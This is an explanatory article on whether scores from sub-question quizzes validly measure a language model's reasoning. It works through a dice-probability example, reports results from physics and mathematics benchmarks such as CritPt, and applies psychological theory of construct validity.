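# Measuring a language model's reasoning through its answers to sub-questions, and whether such measures are valid

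## What does it mean to measure reasoning through sub-questions?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Given a hard problem, it usually writes out a series of steps before its answer. Evaluators want to know how well a model reasons, not just how often it answers correctly. Reading the steps is slow and takes expertise, so many evaluators instead split the hard problem (the parent problem) into smaller questions with short answers (sub-questions). They treat the model's results on these sub-questions as a sign of how well it reasons.

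The sub-questions come from a reference decomposition, a list of steps that an expert or another model has written in advance. A quiz score is any summary of the model's answers, such as the share correct. It is a proxy measure because evaluators use it in place of the model's reasoning, which is harder to measure. The score has what psychologists call construct validity if the evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of reasoning.

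### One problem, four models

Someone rolls two fair dice. What is the probability that at least one shows a six?

The usual solution has two steps. Each die has a 5/6 probability of not showing a six, so the probability that neither shows a six is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. The probability of at least one six is therefore 1 − 25/36 = 11/36. An evaluator could turn these steps into two sub-questions. What is the probability that neither die shows a six? If an event has probability 25/36, what is the probability that it does not happen?

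Now imagine four models. The complement model solves the problem in just this way and gets both sub-questions right.

The guessing model's training text contained this puzzle many times, and the model outputs 11/36 because that fraction tends to follow the question. When the evaluator asks for the chance that neither die shows a six, the model answers 2/3.

The adding model answers both sub-questions correctly, but on the parent problem it adds 1/6 and 1/6 instead of reversing the question, and answers 1/3.

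The counting model goes through the 36 possible pairs. Six pairs have a six on the first die, six have one on the second, and the double six is in both groups, so 11 pairs have at least one six. This solution is valid, but it doesn't require multiplying probabilities, which the model does unreliably. On the first sub-question, it treats the dice like cards drawn without replacement, multiplies 5/6 by 4/5, and answers 2/3.

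| Model | Parent problem (11/36) | Neither die shows a six (25/36) | The opposite event (11/36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | right | right | right |
| Guessing | right | wrong (2/3) | right |
| Adding | wrong (1/3) | right | right |
| Counting | right | wrong (2/3) | right |

An evaluator who looks only at the final answer cannot tell the guessing model from the two that worked the answer out. Scoring only the quiz rates the adding model as highly as the complement model, and above the counting model, which, unlike the adding model, solved the problem. Using both measures helps but is not enough, because the guessing model and the counting model gave the same answers throughout, including the same wrong answer of 2/3, although only the counting model reasoned its way to 11/36.

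The quiz correctly revealed that the counting model has a gap in its knowledge of probability and that the adding model has the pieces of a solution. But it cannot show how any of the four arrived at its answer to the parent problem.

### What "reasoning quality" can refer to

People use "reasoning quality" to mean at least three different things. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, separates two of them. Both concern the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before giving its answer.

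On their definition, a trace is valid when each step is correct under the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. A trace can have either property without the other. Suppose the guessing model had also memorised the textbook's worked solution and copied it out under its remembered answer. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. The adding model's "1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3" is invalid, but it may well be a faithful record of what the model did.

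Nwadike and colleagues propose a simple test of faithfulness, in which an evaluator changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the evaluator overwrites 25/36 with 24/36 in the complement model's trace and lets the model finish, the answer should become 12/36. The guessing model would presumably still write 11/36. Their summary figure is the share of such edits that produce the expected change. They concede that earlier studies found answers that barely changed when researchers planted errors in the trace. They treat this as a reason to measure and improve faithfulness, though a critic might take it as a reason to give up on traces altogether.

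Reasoning competence is a model's general ability to reach conclusions by sound steps on problems of a given kind, including problems nobody has tested it on yet. A single valid trace is weak evidence of competence, since the model may have copied it.

A quiz could provide evidence of competence. A model that can compute the chance that neither die shows a six, and can answer many similar questions, has part of what it needs to solve such problems. A quiz provides almost no evidence of faithfulness, because the model answers each sub-question afresh and the evaluator never examines the computation behind the original answer. Asking separate questions does not check the validity of the trace, but some evaluators look for the expected intermediate results in the trace, which partly checks what the model wrote.

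For the written steps themselves, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, sort the many standards in use into four criteria:

- Factuality: the facts in a step hold up against a reliable source. The narrower form, groundedness, is agreement with the problem as stated, so a trace that gives the dice eight faces is ungrounded.
- Validity: the step contains no logical error or miscalculation. Writing 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/30 fails here.
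- Coherence: earlier steps supply what this step needs. A trace that opens by subtracting 25/36 from 1, with no word on where 25/36 came from, is incoherent even though the subtraction is right.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer. Working out the average roll of a die is correct and gets nowhere.

A step can fail several of these criteria at once. A right answer to a sub-question is some evidence that the model can produce a grounded and valid step. It does not show that the model can produce a coherent or useful one, because whoever wrote the reference decomposition has already decided which steps are worth taking and in what order. The adding model could not make that decision itself. It did not recognize that calculating the chance that "neither die shows a six" would be useful until the quiz supplied that step.

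### Four ways to measure

Checking only the final answer takes the least work, but it can miss flawed reasoning. How often it does so seems to depend heavily on the models and the problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a hand analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the solutions with the right final answer, 12.5% were fully correct for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and none for o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0.

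Newer models look far better on a different kind of problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 130 of these contained no error. Of the other 24, eight had an error that was in a side branch or that the model repaired, seven had a false supplementary claim, and seven had a calculation slip that did not affect the result. Only the remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them answered a question about whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model said "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude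 is the wrong quantity, but the answer was right because the frequency also falls.

About 16% of the right answers came with an error somewhere, and about 1% rested on a bad argument. The difference from the olympiad figures may not reflect progress alone, because the subject is different and Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as a false step, which an olympiad marker might penalise. They also labelled the solutions with the reference answer in view, which they note could make subtle errors in right-answer solutions easier to miss. They judged the reference answer itself to be incorrect or unphysical in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

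Test authors can make guessing harder. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) present research-level physics problems. They avoid answers such as 0, 1/2 or π, which turn up in physics whatever the derivation, and prefer long decimals, large integers and complicated expressions. The guessing model would have found these much harder to guess than a familiar fraction like 11/36.

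Grading the trace comes closest to measuring the argument itself. Nwadike and colleagues suggest two summary figures. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged over all traces. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid. A ten-step trace with one bad step counts as 0.9 in the step validity rate and as zero in the verified solution rate. Neither figure measures whether the steps produced the answer, and both require someone or something that can judge each step.

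An evaluator can detect recall by changing the problem. If each die has eight faces, the answer becomes 15/64. The complement model gets it by subtracting 49/64 from 1, and the counting model by finding 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 pairs out of 64, but the guessing model has no familiar fraction to recall. Only this method, of those described here, separates guessing from counting without anyone reading a trace. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), whose work Nwadike and colleagues describe, applied the idea to school mathematics by replacing a fixed set of questions with many controlled variants. When a model fails on a variant, though, the evaluator can't tell which step went wrong. The adding model would now answer 1/4, and a right-or-wrong score would not show that it can do both parts.

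| Method | Cost | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Low, once there is a sound answer key | Whether the model reached the right result | Guesses, recall, errors that cancel out |
| Grading the trace | High with experts, lower with a model or program | The written argument, step by step | Whether the steps produced the answer |
| Sub-questions | High to write, low to score | Whether the model can do chosen pieces of one solution | Failure to find or join the pieces; other valid routes |
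| Altering the problem | Low where a template exists, otherwise new questions and keys | Whether success survives a change | Which step failed |

### Why evaluators turn to sub-questions

Much of the appeal of sub-questions is that they reduce the need for experts to read full solutions, which takes a lot of time. For *MR-Ben*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people check 5,975 solutions by language models of that time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2. A program could flag wrong final answers, but a person had to read the whole argument of every solution with a right answer in case it was flawed. Two annotators labelled each question, other annotators reviewed the labels, and 14 quality controllers and 4 further supervisors oversaw the work. Harder subjects have fewer qualified readers. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists annotate 174 of their 237 solutions but ran out of resources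 for the rest. Even careful readers often disagree about where the first bad step is.

Some evaluations use another language model to read the reasoning. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic proof grader that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives a reference solution and marking guidelines along with the proof. Its developers call it a reasonable proxy for expert grading, but they base their main results on human experts. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a model judge flagged 15 steps inside solutions with correct answers, and an expert found that 7 of the flags were real errors. A simple arithmetic check was much more reliable for the arithmetic errors it could detect, and 171 of the 189 flags that the expert read were real errors.

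Programs that check arithmetic and similar claims take little compute and are fairly dependable, but they leave much of an argument unchecked. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested automatic checks on intermediate claims, and its checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model.

Sub-questions are meant to let a program check intermediate results as well as the final answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that an expert who grades a physics solution has to verify every step, recognise valid alternative routes and spot subtle loopholes, and that model judges can be unreliable, especially on material beyond their own ability. A script, however, can check a short answer such as a number, a formula or a small piece of code. So besides their 71 full problems, they wrote 190 checkpoints, which are sub-questions at chosen points in the solution, each graded separately.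 More than 50 physicists helped write the problems, but that work is done only once, and scoring each new model afterwards takes little effort.

This has a drawback that is easy to overlook. The expert who could recognise an alternative route is no longer there at grading time. Somebody has fixed one route in advance, and a model like the counting model is graded against that route.

Measures that still rely on experts also depend on the choice of questions. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) pairs research-level proof problems, which mathematicians grade from 0 to 3, with short follow-up questions that a program scores, partly so that many more models can be tested than mathematicians have time to grade. One problem concerns stable graphs, a kind of diagram from algebraic geometry. The model must find a closed formula for the number of such graphs with three edges, for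 every value of a parameter *g* from 2 upwards. In the follow-ups, it must give the number when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000.

Grok-4 and GPT-5 each attempted the problem. One gave a closed formula and earned full marks. The other gave a formula that still required adding up terms from 1 to *g*, and earned 2 out of 3. With the programming tools the models had, either formula is enough to compute all three numbers, so the evaluator could not tell from three correct numbers which formula a model had found. Unlike checkpoints, which test steps toward a solution, these follow-ups test what a solution implies.

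## How are checkpoint quizzes built and scored?

To build and score a checkpoint quiz, an evaluator chooses a parent problem, writes the reference decomposition, turns its steps into questions, sets the reference answers, removes questions that reveal too much, and grades the responses. Choices at each stage can raise or lower a model's score, and even the two-question dice quiz contains two mistakes.

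### Turning a solution into questions

The parent problem needs an answer that a program can check and that the model is unlikely to have seen. Zhu and colleagues wanted CritPt, their set of physics problems, to have answers that people could not find by searching the web. The physicists who wrote the problems altered published results, applied known methods to new systems, or chose calculations left out of published papers.

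An expert then solves the problem and lists the steps. For the dice, the list could be "find the chance of no six, then subtract it from 1" or "count the pairs with a six on the first die, add the pairs with a six on the second, and subtract the double six". The counting model would pass a quiz built on the second list. The expert also decides how large each step is. Small steps are easy to grade, but they leave the model less to work out for itself.

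A line from a solution rarely works as a question by itself. "Subtract this from 1" can't be answered without knowing what "this" is, so the writer has to supply the number. The dice quiz therefore asks, "If an event has probability 25/36, what is the probability that it does not happen?" This wording contains the answer to the other sub-question, so a model given both at once can copy 25/36. The answer to this question, 11/36, is also the answer to the parent problem. If the parent problem came later in the same conversation, the adding model could repeat 11/36 without working it out. Replacing 25/36 with 0.3 would prevent both kinds of copying and still test subtraction from 1.

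The reference answer also needs a fixed form, so that it's clear whether 0.69 counts as 25/36. In CritPt, physicists set a tolerance for each numerical answer, and exact results must match to 12 significant digits by default. For formulas, an algebra program checks whether the model's expression is equivalent to the reference. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model writes a short Python function instead, and a script runs it on test cases that the physicists chose. The model solves the problem in ordinary text before copying its answer into a template, so that it doesn't have to reason and format at the same time.

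Zhu and colleagues report that each full problem took an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort. Drafts typically went through at least three rounds of revision, and the most complex went through as many as ten. During revision, physicists and AI researchers read models' responses together to look for ambiguous wording and loopholes in the problem.

### When to ask the questions

An evaluator can ask each sub-question in a new conversation, ask them one after another, supply the correct answers along the way, or ask them after the model has solved the parent problem. The choice affects the score because the sub-questions and the text before them can contain information that helps the model answer.

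Asking each sub-question in a new conversation gives the model the least help, because it cannot build on earlier answers. Earlier mistakes also cannot affect later answers. The wording of a sub-question still hints at a quantity worth calculating, but the model doesn't see that hint while solving the parent problem if the evaluator asks the parent problem in a separate conversation.

Asking the questions in sequence is closer to how people work through a long problem. Each prompt includes the model's earlier answers, so mistakes carry over. Suppose the guessing model answers 2/3 for the chance of no six, and the evaluator then asks it to subtract its last answer from 1. It answers 1/3, and a script marks this wrong although the subtraction was right. The sequence also hints at how to solve the parent problem. If that problem comes last, the adding model has just worked out 25/36 and may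 well use it correctly. It would then get credit for solving a problem that it fails when the problem is asked on its own.

To keep one mistake from causing others, the evaluator can supply the correct answer to each sub-question before asking the next, which Zhu and colleagues call "oracle carryover". A later step's score then depends less on the earlier steps. But each supplied answer is also a hint, because it confirms that the route is right and gives the model a result to check its method against.

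If the evaluator asks the questions after the model has finished, they cannot help it with the solution. IMProofBench asks its follow-up questions after the proof. However, the model can then copy intermediate results from its own working, so a right answer may only show that it can find the number again. The model can also calculate results that it did not use in its solution. For example, the adding model could calculate 25/36 when asked, although it did not use this number to reach its answer of 1/3.

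Writing subtasks that barely depend on one another also limits the spread of mistakes. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks, each with subtasks that share an aim but don't form a strict chain. Each subtask has a reference answer and a marking scheme for its key steps, and GPT-5 grades the responses against both. The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.27 out of 100. This design makes it easier to see which subtasks a model can do, but the total score depends less on carrying a result from one step to the next, which is much of the difficulty in a long problem.

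### CritPt: physics research in pieces

Zhu and colleagues split 71 full problems, which they call challenges, into two to four checkpoints each, for a total of 190. They published one challenge with its three checkpoints and kept the answers to the rest private, so their main results cover the other 70 challenges and their 187 checkpoints.

Some checkpoints are steps in a long derivation, but others ask for a simpler version of the whole problem, such as one dimension instead of several, or for a special case, such as very high temperature. A model could solve the full problem without working out the special case.

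The published example is about errors in quantum computers, which store information in qubits that noise easily disturbs. The code in this problem spreads the information of two qubits over four, which lets the machine detect many errors but not correct them. Each operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong with probability *p*. The challenge is to find a formula for the fidelity of the prepared state, meaning how closely it matches the intended one, counting only the runs that pass the error checks.

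- Checkpoint 1 uses a smaller circuit with two such operations, and keeps every run. An operation can go wrong in 15 equally likely ways, and 12 of them damage the state, so the answer is (1 − 12*p*/15)².
- Checkpoint 2 uses the same small circuit but discards runs with a detectable error. The answer is now a fraction with powers of *p* above and below the line.
- Checkpoint 3 is the challenge question again, word for word. Its circuit has five such operations, and the formula contains powers up to *p*⁵.

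GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting and without tools, answered checkpoints 1 and 2 correctly in all five runs but failed checkpoint 3 and the challenge every time. When it could write and run code, it solved the challenge in four runs out of five. The physicist who reviewed the responses wrote that checkpoint 3 needs the same general reasoning as checkpoint 2 but much more counting, which calls for a program. So GPT-5 probably failed the challenge because it could not carry out a long calculation without code. Its failure is not good evidence that it had all the ideas but could not combine them.

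Checkpoint 3 repeats the whole question, so if it counts as a part, a model can hardly get every part right and the whole wrong. The few exceptions would come from chance differences between runs or from help that the earlier questions gave. An evaluator comparing parts with the whole should leave such a checkpoint out.

Across the private problems, every model Zhu and colleagues tested scored higher on checkpoints than on challenges. The scores below are averages over five runs.

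| Model (2025 test) | Challenges | Checkpoints, model's own earlier answers | Checkpoints, expert answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), code and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 (high), code | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 (high) | 1.4% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

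Supplying the expert's answers raised the checkpoint score of GPT-5 without tools from 15.3% to 20.0%. This suggests that its own mistakes had held it back, that the supplied answers worked as hints, or both. The weakest models gained nothing, though Zhu and colleagues warn that differences among scores below 3% may be noise.

A model can score higher on checkpoints than on challenges without ever having all the parts of a solution. For example, a model that answered only the easiest of three checkpoints in every challenge would score 33% on checkpoints and zero on challenges. The gap between GPT-5's scores of 5.7% and 15.3% is therefore not the share of problems on which it could do the parts but not the whole.

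Models have since improved a great deal. The Decoder reported 9.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the full challenges. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 35.7%, on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a public leaderboard. The leaderboard covers only the 70 whole challenges, so it doesn't show whether the gap between challenges and checkpoints has narrowed. Zhu and colleagues have released a revised set, CritPt v2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each of its 70 problems five times and uses a hard subset of 40 in its general index of model ability. Models can run code in v2, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 35.7%.

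### Getting a number out of a proof

A question that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion already, so it has no final answer to check, unlike a physics calculation, which ends in a formula or a number. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Depth* when they built Think360°, a set of 1,225 questions that combine text and images. Many of their sources, such as competitions and textbooks, asked for proofs. They picked easily verified numerical relationships or specific conclusions from the original proofs and wrote new questions around them.

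A well-known puzzle shows what this method can achieve and what it can lose. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They cannot, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and removing two opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

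An evaluator could turn the key step into the question, "How many squares of each colour remain?" A program can easily check the answer. But the question supplies the hard part of the proof, which was the idea of looking at the colours. A model can answer 32 and 30 without realizing that the difference rules out a covering. An evaluator could instead ask for the largest number of dominoes that fit on the board, which is 30. This question doesn't mention colour, but a model could find the number by trial and error without having an argument that 31 is impossible.

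Chen and colleagues also adapted puzzle games, for instance by asking whether a particular square is black or white. On a subset of 740 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 46.0% correctly, o3 42.3%, and GPT-4o 16.0%. These scores combine the rewritten proofs with puzzles and ordinary questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the models handle proofs.

Another measure starts from the model's own response. GPT-4o extracts the steps, arranges them in a tree, and judges each one. A model that takes an unusual route therefore doesn't lose points for missing the expected steps. But the score depends on GPT-4o's judgment, which checkable questions were meant to avoid.

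### One hundred problems, several scores

Suppose a model attempts 100 parent problems and, in separate conversations, all of their sub-questions. It passes a problem's quiz if it gets every sub-question right. The results are invented, but the formulas apply to any such test.

| | All parts right | At least one part wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Whole wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
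| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Consistency is the share of solved parent problems on which the model also passes the quiz. The model solved 60 problems and passed the quiz on 48 of these, so its consistency is 48/60 = 80%. On the 40 problems it failed, it passed the quiz 16 times, or 40%. Because these rates differ, the quiz result carries information about whether the model solved the whole problem. If the model had also passed 80% of the quizzes on failed problems, the quiz result would carry no such information.

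Agreement is the share of problems on which both results are right or both are wrong. Here it is (48 + 24)/100 = 72%. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the two results were unrelated, both would be right on 0.60 × 0.64 = 38.4% of the problems and both wrong on 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4%, so they would agree on 52.8%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

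kappa = (0.72 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most for strong models. A model that solves 95% of the problems and passes 95% of the quizzes would reach 90.5% agreement even if the two results were independent, but its kappa would be 0.

The composition gap concerns the 16 problems where the model had all the parts but not the whole. Researchers calculate it in at least three ways:

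- As a share of the problems whose parts are all right, it is 16/64 = 25%. This is the chance that the model fails a problem despite having the parts.
- As a share of all problems, it is 16/100 = 16%. This figure also depends on how often the model has the parts. A weak model that rarely passes a quiz will have a small gap.
- As a difference between two success rates, it is 64 − 60 = 4 percentage points.

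The subtraction can be badly misleading. It takes the 16 problems that the model fails despite getting every part right and subtracts the 12 that it solves despite missing a part, so the two kinds of disagreement cancel. With 16 problems of each kind, the gap would be zero, even though the parts and the whole disagreed on 32 problems out of 100. A reader who sees "a composition gap of 4%" needs to know which calculation produced it, since another could give 25% for the same model.

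Requiring every answer to be right makes a quiz harder to pass as it gets longer. If a model has a 90% chance on each sub-question and its mistakes are independent, it passes 81% of two-question quizzes but only 43% of eight-question quizzes. Splitting a problem into more sub-questions can therefore lower consistency even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging over sub-questions avoids this, but doesn't show whether the model had everything it needed for any one problem.

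### Several attempts at each question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The simplest remedy is to run every question several times and average the results. Artificial Analysis uses the name pass@1 for this average because it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

Some evaluators count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. For example, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%, so allowing eight attempts instead of one raises its score from 20% to 83%.

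Zhu and colleagues reported averages but also used a much stricter rule, counting a problem as "consistently solved" only if at least four of five runs were right. The model with a 20% chance of being right on each run would meet this standard about 0.7% of the time. The same ability can therefore produce a score of 83%, 20% or 0.7%, depending on the rule.

The calculation assumes that every question has the same 20% chance. A model that always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the rest would also average 20%, but eight attempts would leave its score at 20%. Real results lie between these two cases. GPT-5's 5.7% on CritPt corresponds to about 20 correct runs out of 350, and at least 12 of those came from the three challenges it solved consistently. Extra attempts would therefore have helped it much less than the calculation implies.

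Comparing a model's results on sub-questions with its results on the parent problem is misleading when the two get different numbers of attempts. Suppose a problem has two sub-questions, and the model has a 20% chance of answering each correctly on any attempt. With one attempt at each, it gets both right 4% of the time. With eight attempts at each, where one correct answer is enough, this rises to 69%. If the parent problem still gets only one attempt, the model will seem to get all the parts right but the whole wrong on many problems, and the evaluator will find a large composition gap that comes mostly from the scoring rule.

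### Guessing and answer options

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but blind guessing will get a quarter of four-option questions right on average. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses blindly on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 70% would then mean that it answered 60% without guessing. Repeated attempts make guessing a bigger problem, since eight blind guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 90% of the time.

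In the table of 100 problems, guessing would make the model look better on consistency and worse on the composition gap, even though its knowledge and its answers to the parent problems stay the same. Suppose each of the 36 failed quizzes contains exactly one sub-question that the model cannot answer, and the evaluator gives that question four options. The model would then pass an average of 9 of these quizzes by luck. Three of them would belong to problems it solved, raising consistency from 80% to 51/60 = 85%. The other six would belong to problems it failed, raising the composition gap from 25% to 22/73, or about 30%.

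Zhu and colleagues mostly avoid questions with answer options. In the rare cases where a physics question has to be yes-or-no, they ask a set of related questions and give credit only if all the answers are right. With three questions in a set, blind guessing would earn credit one time in eight.

Options can also help a model that isn't guessing blindly, because it can rule some out or work backwards. Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, describe a model that started a quantum mechanics problem correctly and then invented an expression to fit one of the options. To address this, they reveal the question in stages. The model first gets the question without its options and writes a free answer. Another model, or the same one in a new role, then gets only this answer and the options, and picks the option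 that fits best. A program can check the choice. The stages divide up the information in the question, so the evaluator doesn't need a reference decomposition.

Yan and colleagues tested six modest-sized open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the best model led the worst by 37.4 points in the ordinary format. With staged questions, the lead shrank to between 12.1 and 21.2 points, depending on which model matched the answers to the options. On the larger GPQA-Main set, the lead fell from 29.2 points to between 15.2 and 17.9. They conclude that ordinary multiple-choice tests exaggerate the differences between models.

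Some of the difference comes from failures to extract answers. Llama 3.1-8B, the worst model on GPQA-Diamond, scored 20.7% in the ordinary format, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Yan and colleagues note that their program still often failed to find an answer in Llama's responses. With staged questions, this problem disappeared for all of the models. But Llama's formatting trouble doesn't explain the whole difference. Without Llama, the gap among the other five models still shrinks from 27.8 points in the ordinary format to between about 12 and 21 with staged questions. The strongest model, Phi-4, fell from 58.1% to between 47.5% and 51.5% once it could no longer see the options while working.

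The result also depends on the model that does the matching. Yan and colleagues gave several models the expert explanations that come with GPQA, and the models picked the right option for 95.5% to 99.3% of them. This shows that the matching works when the explanation is correct, but not what happens when the free answer is vague or fits none of the options. In those cases the matching model still has to choose an option, and it will sometimes choose correctly by luck or from its own knowledge. This could raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, which would narrow the gap further.

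On school mathematics, splitting the problem into stages may itself have raised scores. The model first saw a problem with letters instead of numbers and wrote a general formula. A matching model turned the formula into code, and a program then put the numbers in. Gemma 2-9B's score rose from 21 correct answers out of 100 to at least 70, and Phi-4's from 52 to 91. Part of this rise is probably because the software for the ordinary test did not present questions in the chat format meant for these models. Yan and colleagues also read some of the staged responses and found the reasoning clearer, which they take as a sign that the method measures ability more accurately. A sceptic could reply that asking for the formula before giving the numbers is a form of teaching, so the higher score reflects that help as well as the model's ability.

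## What must hold before a quiz score says anything about reasoning?

A sceptic could agree with Yan and colleagues about a model's score with staged questions but disagree about what the score measures, and running the test again wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer, since they test qualities such as anxiety or intelligence that nobody can observe directly. Evaluators can use psychologists' work on construct validity to specify what must be true of a quiz score before it counts as evidence of reasoning.

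### Where the idea comes from

A test is easy to check when there is an agreed outcome to compare it with. An airline can check a test for choosing pilots by rating the pilots a year after they take it and seeing whether those with higher scores get higher ratings. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which there is no agreed outcome. Of the four kinds of validity it lists, predictive and concurrent validity compare the test with an independent measure, as the airline does. Content validity is about whether the questions fairly sample what the test should cover. Construct validity is for tests of qualities that have no such independent measure.

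Reasoning competence has no adequate independent measure against which to check a quiz score. Success on the parent problem can't serve as one, because a model that guesses can also succeed. An expert's judgment of the written argument comes closer, but the model may have copied the argument.

Cronbach and Meehl's solution was a "nomological network", a set of claims about how the quality relates to other qualities and to things people can observe. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the Greek root as "lawful". Each claim yields a prediction. If the dice quiz measures reasoning about probability, then models that pass it should also do better with eight-faced dice. Training on probability, but not on capital cities, should raise a model's score. Rewording the questions should barely change the score. When a prediction fails, either the test is poor or the theory behind it is wrong.

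This is a lot of work, and even psychologists often skip it. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers use the term widely but seldom follow the advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Samuel Messick, an American psychologist, later argued that the separate kinds of validity are different kinds of evidence for a single judgment about whether the scores support people's interpretation of them. On this view, whether a test is valid depends on how its scores are interpreted. The dice quiz may be a valid measure of whether a model can do two particular calculations but a poor measure of whether it reasons soundly about probability. Messick also named two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, as the dice quiz leaves out the decision to work with the opposite event, or its scores can depend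 on something else, such as whether the model writes fractions in the form the script accepts.

Michael Kane, who works on educational testing, turned this into a procedure. The evaluator writes down every inference between the responses and the conclusion, then looks for the weakest one. A quiz requires three inferences: that the marks correctly record the model's answers, that the score indicates how the model would do on similar questions, and that this ability indicates how the model reasons when it faces a whole problem. Answer tolerances and repeated runs help with the marks and the sampling, but they don't support the third inference, from sub-questions to whole problems.

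Evidence for an interpretation of a score can come from the content of the questions, how the score relates to other measures, and how test-takers reach their answers. Psychologists study how people reach their answers by asking them to think aloud. A language model's trace resembles thinking aloud, but it may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer.

### What developers of AI tests usually check

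In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in 445 articles that introduced tests of language models. The articles came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 specialists read them. Reasoning was the stated subject of 18.5% of the articles.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. About half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence or argument that their test was valid. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of another test that measures a similar quality, though such comparisons are among the easiest evidence to collect. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

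These percentages are approximate. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately (average kappa of about 0.52). The review also leaves out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference. But the shortage of evidence is large enough that these problems are unlikely to change the overall conclusion much.

Bean and colleagues recommend that a test of a quality with several components measure each one separately, which partly supports using sub-questions. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its developers wrote that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning together, so a single score can't show which of these a model lacks. GSM8K also requires arithmetic, which its developers did not want to measure, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would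 make a calculator part of the test, because otherwise two teams could report different scores for the same model.

Measuring components separately only helps if the evaluator has found the right ones. For reasoning, these probably include choosing the steps as well as carrying them out.

### Many scores, fewer abilities

Statistics can help check whether tests meant to measure the same ability do so. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on these tests should correlate less strongly with scores on, say, history questions, which is called discriminant validity. Without it, the tests may only be measuring how good a model is in general.

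A latent factor model expresses both ideas in one equation:

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is the list of one model's test scores, *f* lists its levels of a few hidden abilities (the factors), and *L* holds the weights for how much each test depends on each ability. The term *e* is whatever is specific to one test, such as a confusing instruction. The analyst sees only the scores and estimates the rest. Two tests of the same ability should have large weights on the same factor.

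In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted statistical models of this kind to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. A language model's level on this factor correlated with its number of parameters, and Kearns suspected that the factor measured little more than size.

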